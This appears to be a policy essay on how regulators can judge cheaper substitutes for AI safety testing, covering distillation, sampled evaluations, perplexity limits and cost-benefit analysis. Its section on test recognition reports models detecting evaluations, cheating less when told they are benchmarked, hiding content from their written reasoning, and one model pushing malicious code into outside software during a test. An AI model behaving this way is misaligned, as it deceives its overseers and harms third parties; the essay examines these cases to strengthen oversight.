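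This matters for step 2 of the method above, because a partly randomised student is a damaged copy of its teacher. It keeps some of the shared starting point that seems to let traits pass from teacher to student, as well as traces of the suppressed ability. Lee and colleagues found that more randomisation gave more resistance, as we would expect from either mechanism. The settings with the least randomisation, which take the least compute, therefore deserve the most suspicion.

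The safest student starts from new random weights rather than the teacher's saved initial weights. Another company's finished model would also avoid a shared origin, but it may already have the dangerous ability.

The objection seems weaker for suppressed abilities than for traits like a love of cats. The cat-loving teacher was displaying its trait while it wrote the numbers, whereas a well-suppressed teacher isn't using the ability. There is also direct evidence, though only from very small models. In the Korean experiment, the random students copied teachers that still had a good deal of recoverable Korean, yet they learned it much more slowly than those teachers did. The objection seems stronger for dispositions that the developer never thought to suppress, such as a habit of deceiving testers.

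Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. They have found it in several OpenAI models and in smaller open ones from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. If that is right, a student whose parameters are all trained should be at less risk. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on the open models, and its explanation may not cover OpenAI's. For now, using a fresh student is a small precaution compared with the harm that being wrong could cause.

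### What the developer should show

The most useful evidence is a comparison in miniature. A developer that can't afford to retrain its largest model can still train four small ones:

| Small model | How the developer makes it | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trains it on all the data | Shows that the tests can detect the ability |
| Teacher | Suppresses the ability in the original | Shows how much the edit achieves alone |
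| Student | Distils the teacher with the method proposed for the large model | Shows what the substitute achieves |
| Filtered reference | Trains it from scratch without the dangerous material | Shows the result that the student has to match |

Independent testers should then give all four models the same several kinds of further training and track their scores throughout. They should use several kinds because a defence that resists one can fail against another. RepNoise, for example, resisted some kinds of further training well but was much easier to undo when testers first disturbed the model's parameters slightly. The testers should report the worst result for each model and treat even that as a likely overestimate of its resistance, because a cleverer attacker may do better. They should also supply relevant text to the student and the reference to find out whether both have the same gap.

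The regulator should apply its margin to the scores themselves. Lee and colleagues report how much of the distance between the edited teacher and the filtered model the student has covered, which is informative, but a poor teacher can inflate it. Suppose that after further training the filtered model scores 30% on a hazardous task and the student scores 33%. If the teacher scores 60%, the student has covered 90% of the distance. If a worse teacher scores 90%, the same student has covered 95%. The student is no safer in the second case, and it would fail a 2-point margin in both.

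Some tests have to use the full-sized student. The developer can measure its general abilities, how its resistance to further training compares with its teacher's, and whether it has picked up any unwanted tendencies. The developer should also disclose how the student's parameters were initialized and what text it was trained on. But the developer can't supply a full-sized model retrained on filtered data, so the regulator has to decide how far to trust a comparison between smaller models.

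### How far small results carry over

The largest model for which Lee and colleagues had a reference trained on filtered data contained 300 million parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 9,000 times as many. Evidence supports filtered pretraining at 6.9 billion parameters, but we can infer little from it about whether a distilled student would match a model pretrained that way.

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Larger models are better at using the remaining material to work out what a filter removed, so a filtered model and a student could both regain an ability that their small versions never had. A very small model can't write a working exploit whatever its training, so its failure to do so after distillation doesn't show that distillation removed the ability. The developer can test easier tasks in the same field, but then someone has to argue that a model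 that loses the ability to do those tasks also loses the dangerous ability. The trouble with the 2-billion-parameter student also suggests that the amount of distillation needed may change with model size.

A single comparison between small models is weak evidence about a frontier model. The developer could get better evidence by repeating the comparison at three or four sizes, each several times larger than the last, and checking whether the gap between the distilled model and the one retrained on filtered data shrinks, holds steady or grows. It should then predict how the full-sized distilled model will score after further training, and register the prediction with the regulator before anyone runs the test. If the model regains the removed ability much faster than predicted, the small models were a poor guide, and the regulator should not treat distillation as equivalent to filtered retraining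 for that model. If the prediction holds, the regulator has some reason to rely on the trend, but it should be more cautious if the developer intends to publish the model's parameters.

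## Judging sampled evaluations against exhaustive testing

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of what users will ask of an edited or distilled model. Exhaustive testing works for simple software, such as a program that reads a form with 12 yes-or-no boxes, because a tester can run all 4,096 possible forms. Adding one free-text box makes that impossible, because there are far too many possible twenty-word prompts alone. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so one safe answer doesn't guarantee that the same prompt will get a safe answer again. An agent that works on a task for hours keeps meeting new situations, many of them caused by its own earlier actions.

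A regulator can therefore only ask what a larger sample might have revealed. That could be a lot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model does something unacceptable in a fraction *p* of its uses. It passes one randomly chosen trial with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability

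(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is close to

*p* = 3 / *n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound. The last column of the table applies this bound to a model with 100 million uses a day.

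| Independent trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The model may do much better than the bound, or may never fail. But a developer with 30,000 clean trials cannot statistically rule out several thousand failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working recipes for a nerve agent.

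A few failures don't make the calculation useless. The bound becomes about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts rarely are. Testers often write a few hundred templates and then have a computer vary the names, wording or language. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too.

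Suppose a developer produces 30,000 prompts from 300 templates, 100 from each. Let the correlation between prompts from the same template be 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that one result reveals nothing about another and 1 means that all 100 results are the same. A standard correction, which is only a rough guide for very rare failures, gives the number of independent prompts that the set is worth:

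30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 594

The upper bound is then 3/594, or about 0.5%, which is fifty times the figure the developer would have reported. At 100 million uses a day, there could be as many as 500,000 failures daily.

Producing more versions of each template hardly helps. At this correlation, 300 templates can't provide an effective sample of more than 600 independent prompts, however many versions each has, while writing another 300 templates would double the effective sample.

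A test with no failures can't show how strong the correlation is, because every result is the same. The developer can estimate it on a model that fails more often, such as an older one or a version with its safeguards switched off. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to count each template as one trial, which leaves 300 trials and a bound of 1%.

### Failures that nobody counts

Testers also have to detect the failures, and few can read 30,000 answers carefully, so they usually have software grade them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. Since the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. If a grader misses one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate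 after 300 trials with no detected failures rises from 1% to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

Testers can also leave relevant tests out of their search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

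The rate was about 1 in 47,000 by the first count and about 1 in 120 million by the last. The second figure is almost no use for judging how risky the tests with internet access were, because the first stage of the scan flagged only 2% of the transcripts for signs of such access. A developer can make any failure rate look tiny by adding trials in which the model could not have failed.

### Acceptance sampling in industry

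A cartridge factory can't test its whole output either, because testing a cartridge uses it up. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed *acceptance sampling* for such cases. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The US military used similar sampling plans to buy supplies in the Second World War.

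Every plan has two error rates. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a good one. The inspector must first decide what failure rates count as good and bad. In the table, 0.1% counts as good and 1% as bad, and the entries show how often each of two plans would pass a model.

| True failure rate | 300 trials, no failures allowed | 630 trials, up to two failures allowed |
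|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

Both plans pass a bad model only one time in twenty, even though the first sounds stricter. The main difference is that the first rejects about a quarter of good models, while the second rejects about 3%. The second plan is more lenient towards models between good and bad, so a regulator that objects to a rate of 0.5% should set its limit there and ask for more trials.

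For the worst harms, a regulator may still want to allow no failures. A regulator would struggle to defend approving a model that had given two testers a recipe for a nerve agent. It could reasonably require the developer to find the cause and then start a new test, even though this will sometimes delay a good model.

The industrial method can be applied to AI, but with two difficulties. First, an inspector can sample from any part of a batch, but nobody has a list of the prompts that people will send next year. Second, a developer can train the model on the exact prompts it failed and then repeat the test. The model could then pass without having improved on other prompts, so a repeat test needs new ones.

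### Shortened and adaptive benchmarks

Many tests measure average ability rather than rare failures, and a small sample can estimate their results surprisingly well. MMLU is a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues showed that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on the full set with an average error of about two percentage points. With 100 randomly chosen questions, the error would typically be about three points for a model that scores 80%.

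The choice of questions relies on *item response theory*, which exam designers developed for people. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and each test-taker an ability *θ* (theta). In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The theory measures how much a question reveals about ability by multiplying the chance of a right answer by the chance of a wrong one. The result is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of being right and less than 0.05 when it has a 95% chance. An *adaptive test* therefore matches each new question to the current estimate of ability, as some university entrance exams do.

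The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same theory to combine many benchmarks into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this lets evaluators estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks.

These methods save so much testing because they predict a model's answers to questions it wasn't given. The predictions are based on the performance of earlier models, whose abilities tended to go together. An edited model may not fit this pattern. If a developer has suppressed a model's knowledge of biology but not chemistry, its good chemistry answers will lead the method to overestimate its knowledge of biology. The method could also underestimate an unusually strong dangerous skill if the model's other abilities are average.

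A shortened benchmark inherits the faults of the full one. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. A regulator could accept a short test for comparing general ability, for example where the EU's code of practice allows lighter testing of similar models. It shouldn't accept one as evidence that a failure is rare, because designers choose the questions to estimate an average and may leave out the unusual cases where a rare failure would appear.

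### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues found a way to get more information from a test that turns up no harmful answers. A tester normally records only whether each answer was harmful. But every prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it is only one in a million. The researchers measure these probabilities for a few hundred prompts and study how the highest ones grow as the set gets larger.

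Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. Narrowing the group tenfold cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that each further tenfold narrowing does the same. The exponent would then be about 2.7 for the most dangerous 0.01%, a chance of 1 in 460, and about 1.8 for the most dangerous 0.001%, a chance of 1 in 60. A developer could therefore expect a set of 100,000 prompts to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 did so only once in 10,000.

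The researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities after transforming them with two logarithms. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, provides the mathematical support for this method.

The test of the method used requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. Some of the remaining forecasts missed by far more than tenfold, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

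Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate quickly, but a user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The typical error was only about a factor of 1.5.

Small risks can add up over many attempts. A prompt that breaks a model once in 1,000 attempts, on average, has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once if someone sends it 1,000 times. A model can therefore be unsafe at scale even if no prompt reliably breaks it.

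More recent results are encouraging but come from a less demanding test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment on 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. The researchers estimated the harm from 30% of the prompts and used this to forecast the worst harm among the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but they covered only about twice as many prompts as the researchers had measured. The task would also be easier if paraphrases of the same question appeared in both groups.

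Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over increases of up to a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million uses a day is a hundred-thousandfold increase, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, and they may be right. But the forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which may not hold because people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it fails.

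A forecast is therefore most useful for deciding where to test further. A regulator that does rely on one could multiply the forecast probability by ten. In the comparison of 900 and 90,000 requests, the larger figure would have been high enough at least 86% of the time.

### How on-road tests caught Volkswagen

All of these calculations are valid only if the product behaves the same way in the test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were being tested and emitted less, so repeating the laboratory tests any number of times would not have revealed their emissions on the road.

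The official US emissions test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the study and expected it to show that diesels built for strict US limits were clean. The BMW mostly was, but the two Volkswagens, which had both passed laboratory tests, were not. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

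The researchers published the results in 2014, and California's air regulator began asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator retested them and found emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after US regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

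Tests of three cars with less accurate instruments revealed more than years of precise laboratory tests, because the laboratory results had a very large bias.

Regulators then made the tests more realistic and harder to predict. Within a week of making the case public, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet, without saying which ones. From September 2017 the EU required new types of car to pass a test on the road, with an allowance for instrument error. EU law now also requires national authorities to check cars already in use, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to rely on a specially prepared car for approval.

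### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also detect that it is being tested. Typical cues are implausibly easy opportunities to misbehave, invented company names and files that would not normally be left accessible.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported evidence that AI models can recognize when they are being evaluated. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

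A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without being convinced of it, and even a model that suspects a test may behave as it otherwise would. But the finding weakens any inference from a clean record. If the model had also considered this possibility in 96% of the 30,000 clean trials discussed above, a sceptical regulator would count only the other 1,200, and the upper bound would rise from 0.01% to 0.25%. Even that bound may be too low, because the 1,200 are not a random selection and may be the trials with the least temptation to misbehave.

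The testers also depend heavily on what the model writes down. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long passages. If a later model mentions tests in only 10% of cases, it could be suspecting them less often or just writing about its suspicions less often. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, conclude that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected.

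A regulator most needs to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this directly by adding a line to a task that identified it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried the line in a single artificial environment. Still, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so the result bears on AISI's finding.

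Anthropic has looked inside the model for signs of the same thing. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its tools linked an awareness of being tested to a real choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, since a regulator can't correct for a bias without knowing its size and direction.

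During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reconstructions of the incident, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

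Test recognition weakens a clean result much more than a bad one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found good reason to reject the argument that a model isn't trying to hurt anyone if it believes its victims are simulated. In their reconstructions, Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model mentions a simulation.

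The best remedy is probably to test models in real use, as worked for cars. Testers can build prompts from real use, with users' permission or after removing personal details, and can check a sample of what the model does after release. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest using past traffic or a small trial release. Where that isn't possible, the developer should run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and report both results.

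### Perplexity as a cheap yardstick

Testing behaviour is slow and models may recognise the tests, so a measure that doesn't depend on behaviour is attractive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on a collection of its own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, at which point its models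 began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Under the proposal, each developer would promise not to cross an agreed limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea of common limits a week later. The measurement takes little work because it needs no grader and every token of text gives a result. A developer can also make it on the raw model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, so there is probably less of a problem with the model recognizing that it is being tested.

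Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training, but he objected to basing a limit on it.

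Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. If developers agreed to limit only the loss, they could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the numbers, and that a developer could easily game the measure.

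OpenAI's own graph supports the main objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart and differ enormously in what they can do. He still considers perplexity one useful measure among others.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The 95% confidence interval for the share of progress that would continue runs from 35% to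 75%. Developers might also put more effort into later training once a limit applied.

Ivanov's data weaken the objection about comparability. Models ranked in much the same order whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, and he adjusted for the different ways models divide text into tokens. A neutral body could therefore measure every model on one secret collection of text. Gaming is harder to prevent, because under a limit developers benefit from a worse score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it treats such text as impossible.

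A regulator could still require full testing once a model's perplexity crosses a set limit. The EU's AI Act already uses training computation to identify models that need closer attention, and perplexity would also detect improvements that come from more efficient training. But the regulator shouldn't treat a model that hasn't crossed the limit as safe, because that would mean skipping the tests that cover perplexity's known blind spot.

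### What a sampling plan must state

A regulator should have a complete, separate written testing plan for each serious danger before the first trial. In the example below, a developer wants to show that its model gives useful help to fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who ask it how to make a nerve agent.

| What the plan states | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure, and how many the graders miss | Any answer that two chemists agree would help; the graders missed 10% of the harmful answers that an auditor mixed in |
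| Which uses the sample represents, and how testers chose it | Deliberate requests for a nerve agent, half from past attempts at misuse and half newly written by outside experts |
| How many trials are independent | 7,000 separately written requests, with one trial of each |
| The rule for passing, and both error rates | At most two detected failures; a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails 0.01% of the time has a 3% chance of being rejected |
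| Exactly what the testers test | The version for release, with the same tools and safeguards that users will get |
| How the testers check for test recognition | They repeat 1,000 requests with an added line announcing a test, and report any difference |
| How far the developer extrapolates | A separate forecast for users who try repeatedly, multiplied by ten |
| What happens after a failed test | The developer finds the cause, the testers write new requests, and the developer reports every attempt |

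## Weighing the cost saved against the harm of a wrong acceptance

A regulator that knows roughly how often a substitute will pass an unsafe model must still decide whether the savings justify the extra errors. A simple rule is to accept the substitute if the money and time it saves outweigh the harm its additional errors will cause on average. The rule is useful only where the law leaves the regulator a choice. If a court has ordered retraining, for example, the size of the savings is irrelevant.

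### The rule as a formula

The regulator should accept the substitute if

*S* + *D* > *p* × *a* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L*

where:

- *S* is the money saved by using the substitute instead of the reference procedure;
- *D* is the harm avoided by finishing sooner;
- *p* is the share of products that are unsafe to begin with;
- *a* is the additional share of unsafe products that the substitute passes;
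- *H* is the harm from one false acceptance, counting everyone it affects;
- *r* is the additional share of safe products that the substitute rejects, which is negative if it rejects fewer;
- *L* is the loss from one false rejection, such as a useful product that never reaches anyone.

In an invented example, retraining costs $100 million and the substitute $2 million. One model in ten is unsafe. Retraining misses 10% of the unsafe models, meaning that they go on to release with the danger still there, and the substitute misses 30%. The substitute therefore saves $98 million and adds a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of a false acceptance. If the two procedures take equally long and reject equally many safe models, the substitute pays only if a false acceptance costs less than

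$98 million / 0.02 = $4.9 billion

The regulator only has to judge whether the harm is above or below this break-even point, so it doesn't need an exact figure. The table shows how the break-even point moves when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| None | $4.9 billion |
| Retraining costs $500 million | $24.9 billion |
| Retraining costs $10 million | $400 million |
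| The substitute is free | $5 billion |
| One model in 100 is unsafe | $49 billion |
| Half of all models are unsafe | $980 million |
| The substitute misses 12% of unsafe models | $49 billion |
| The substitute misses 50% of unsafe models | $2.45 billion |
| The substitute rejects 5% more of the safe models, at a loss of $100 million each | $4.7 billion |
| Retraining takes six months longer, and each month does $5 million of harm | $6.4 billion |

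The substitute's price hardly matters, so a regulator has good reason to ask for a more expensive version that misses less. If spending $6 million instead of $2 million cut the miss rate from 30% to 20%, the break-even point would rise to $9.4 billion.

The share of unsafe models matters much more, and it may depend on the rule. If developers can choose between the procedures, those who suspect their models are unsafe have the most to gain from the more lenient one. If 30% of the models submitted for the substitute were unsafe, the break-even point would fall to about $1.6 billion.

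The developer can often edit the current model for $2 million while training a new one, so the delay from retraining is a weaker argument for accepting a substitute than it seems.

### When a rodent study is worth its price

Toxicologists and economists were making calculations like this in the 1980s. The standard test for whether a chemical causes cancer was to dose rodents for most of their lives, which was slow and expensive. Omenn and Lave (1986), in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, observed that most chemicals people encounter had never been properly tested for carcinogenicity. They thought the newest laboratory tests were accurate enough to screen these chemicals.

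Two years later, Lave and Omenn (1988), in *Screening Toxic Chemicals*, worked out that the value of such a test depends on how many carcinogens it catches, how many harmless chemicals it clears, its price, and the cost to society of each kind of mistake. They showed that the best test need not be the most accurate or the cheapest.

In the retraining example, suppose a third procedure costs $100,000 but misses 80% of unsafe models, and each false acceptance does $1 billion of harm. Adding each procedure's price to the average harm from its misses gives a total per model of $110 million for retraining, $32 million for the original substitute and about $80 million for the third procedure. The original substitute has the lowest total in this case, but retraining does if a false acceptance does $10 billion of harm.

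Lave and Omenn also took part in a 1988 analysis that compared the lifetime rodent study with no testing, which Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) describe as a classic in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*. The analysis sorted chemicals by whether they cause cancer in people and whether the rodent study is positive, and concluded that the study isn't cost-effective for most chemicals. This shows that a gold standard can cost more than the information it provides is worth, though it doesn't prove that a cheaper test is good enough.

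This kind of calculation is called *value-of-information analysis*. EPA's draft *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023) explains the basic method, which is to multiply the expected reduction in the chance of a wrong decision by the consequences of being wrong, then compare the result with the price of the information. A test that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense, however accurate it is.

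### The EPA's five-day test

The EPA used the method to compare a new five-day rat study with the traditional two-year rodent study. In the short study, researchers give rats different doses of a chemical and measure gene activity in 12 tissues. They find the highest dose that causes no coordinated change in gene activity, convert it to a human dose and divide by safety factors. This gives a daily dose that is unlikely to harm people. The EPA derives the same kind of dose from the long study.

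In *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, 2024), EPA toxicologist Alison Harrill compares limits based on earlier short gene-activity studies with the agency's existing limits for 20 chemicals. The two limits typically differed by a factor of 2.3. For dichloroacetic acid, the limit from the short study was almost nine times as high as the existing one, so relying on it would have allowed far more exposure.

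The EPA weighed this loss of accuracy against the savings in time and money. In one of Harrill's examples, 100,000 people are exposed to a chemical that costs each of them $10,000 a year in illness. Acting after two years instead of five saves $3 billion, or 750 times the price of the long study. The example is extreme because everyone exposed becomes ill, but it shows why speed can matter much more than the cost of testing.

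The researchers ran 360 scenarios, half for each of two hypothetical regulators. One restricts a chemical when the health benefits exceed the cost of control, and the other when the risk is clearly above a fixed limit. The table gives costs, times and two of the scenarios, with benefits added up over 20 years.

| | Five-day study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | About $200,000 | About $4 million |
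| Time until the assessment is finished | Under a year | 8 years |
| Net benefit at medium exposure, for a regulator that weighs costs and benefits | $101 billion | −$26 billion |
| Net benefit at low exposure, for a regulator with a fixed risk limit | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

For the regulator that weighs costs and benefits, the short study was the best choice in 82% of scenarios. No testing was best in the other 18%, including scenarios with very high exposure, where the harm from even a few months' delay outweighed the value of the information and the regulator would do better to act on what it already knew. For the regulator with a fixed limit, no testing was best in 7.2% of scenarios. Among the rest, the short study was best in 89% when measured by net benefit and 99% when measured by return on each dollar of testing. The average benefit was $44 billion for the cost-benefit regulator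 and $81 billion for the fixed-limit regulator.

The low-exposure result is an important exception. With a fixed risk limit, the long study produced the larger net benefit in all three main low-exposure scenarios. When exposure is low, little harm builds up during an eight-year wait, so the extra accuracy can be worth more than the time saved by a shorter study.

Outside scientists had reviewed the draft in 2023. Their *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (2024) was broadly favourable, but it attributed the results mainly to the differences in time and cost, and warned against treating the results as support for abandoning the long study elsewhere. The analysis assumed that nothing was known beforehand about a chemical's toxicity, which is rarely true. It also put no value on identifying the kind of harm a chemical does, which the short study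 can't do, and ignored the risks of whatever replaces a restricted chemical.

The reviewers asked for more variation in the assumed times and costs, and the later scenarios included some in which the traditional process took 6 or 14 years. The short study's share for the regulator that weighs costs and benefits rose only from 81% to 82%. The EPA adopted the short study in March 2024, but only for chemicals with no suitable toxicity data from animals or people. That restriction is sensible because those are the chemicals for which the analysis assumed the right starting point.

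### Screening first and settling the doubtful cases

A regulator can use *two-stage testing*, which screens every product with the cheap procedure and uses the reference procedure only to settle doubtful cases. With approximate unlearning, for example, the developer would edit every model and retrain only when tests of the edit gave an unclear result.

Return to the example in which the substitute misses 30% of unsafe models. Suppose it can also report a result as doubtful, as some chemical tests do near their cut-offs. It now clearly passes 10% of unsafe models, clearly fails 50% and finds 40% doubtful. It also finds 15% of safe models doubtful. The share that goes on to retraining is

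0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 17.5%

so the average cost per model is $2 million + 0.175 × $100 million = $19.5 million. Retraining misses 10% of the doubtful unsafe models, or 4% of all unsafe models. Together with the 10% that the screen clearly passes, the two stages miss 14%. The table adds the average harm from misses to the cost of each approach.

| Harm of one false acceptance | Substitute alone | Two stages | Retraining alone |
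|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | **$17 million** | $27 million | $105 million |
| $5 billion | $152 million | **$90 million** | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $720 million | **$600 million** |

The substitute alone is cheapest up to a harm of about $1.1 billion, two-stage testing from there to about $20 billion, and retraining alone above that. The original comparison, with its break-even point of $4.9 billion, left out two-stage testing, which is often the best option.

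These figures assume that retraining is as reliable on doubtful cases as on others. It may not be, because a case that is hard for one procedure may also be hard for the other. If all of retraining's misses fell among the doubtful models, the two stages would miss 20% of unsafe models instead of 14%, and retraining alone would become the better choice at about $8 billion.

The more serious weakness is that nobody rechecks a clear pass. If a model has learned to hide an ability, or an edit has only suppressed it, the screen may still give the model a clear pass. Two-stage testing works well only when the screen's mistakes tend to fall among its doubtful results. The regulator should check this on models it knows to be unsafe before relying on the screen.

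### Unknown probabilities

The formula needs probabilities that often aren't available. Slides from the consulting firm IEc cite a 2010 workshop report that called value-of-information analysis potentially valuable but hard to carry out, partly because it requires extensive data on probabilities and on how new information would change them. This is a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals, because no one has a long record of unsafe language models from which to calculate *p*.

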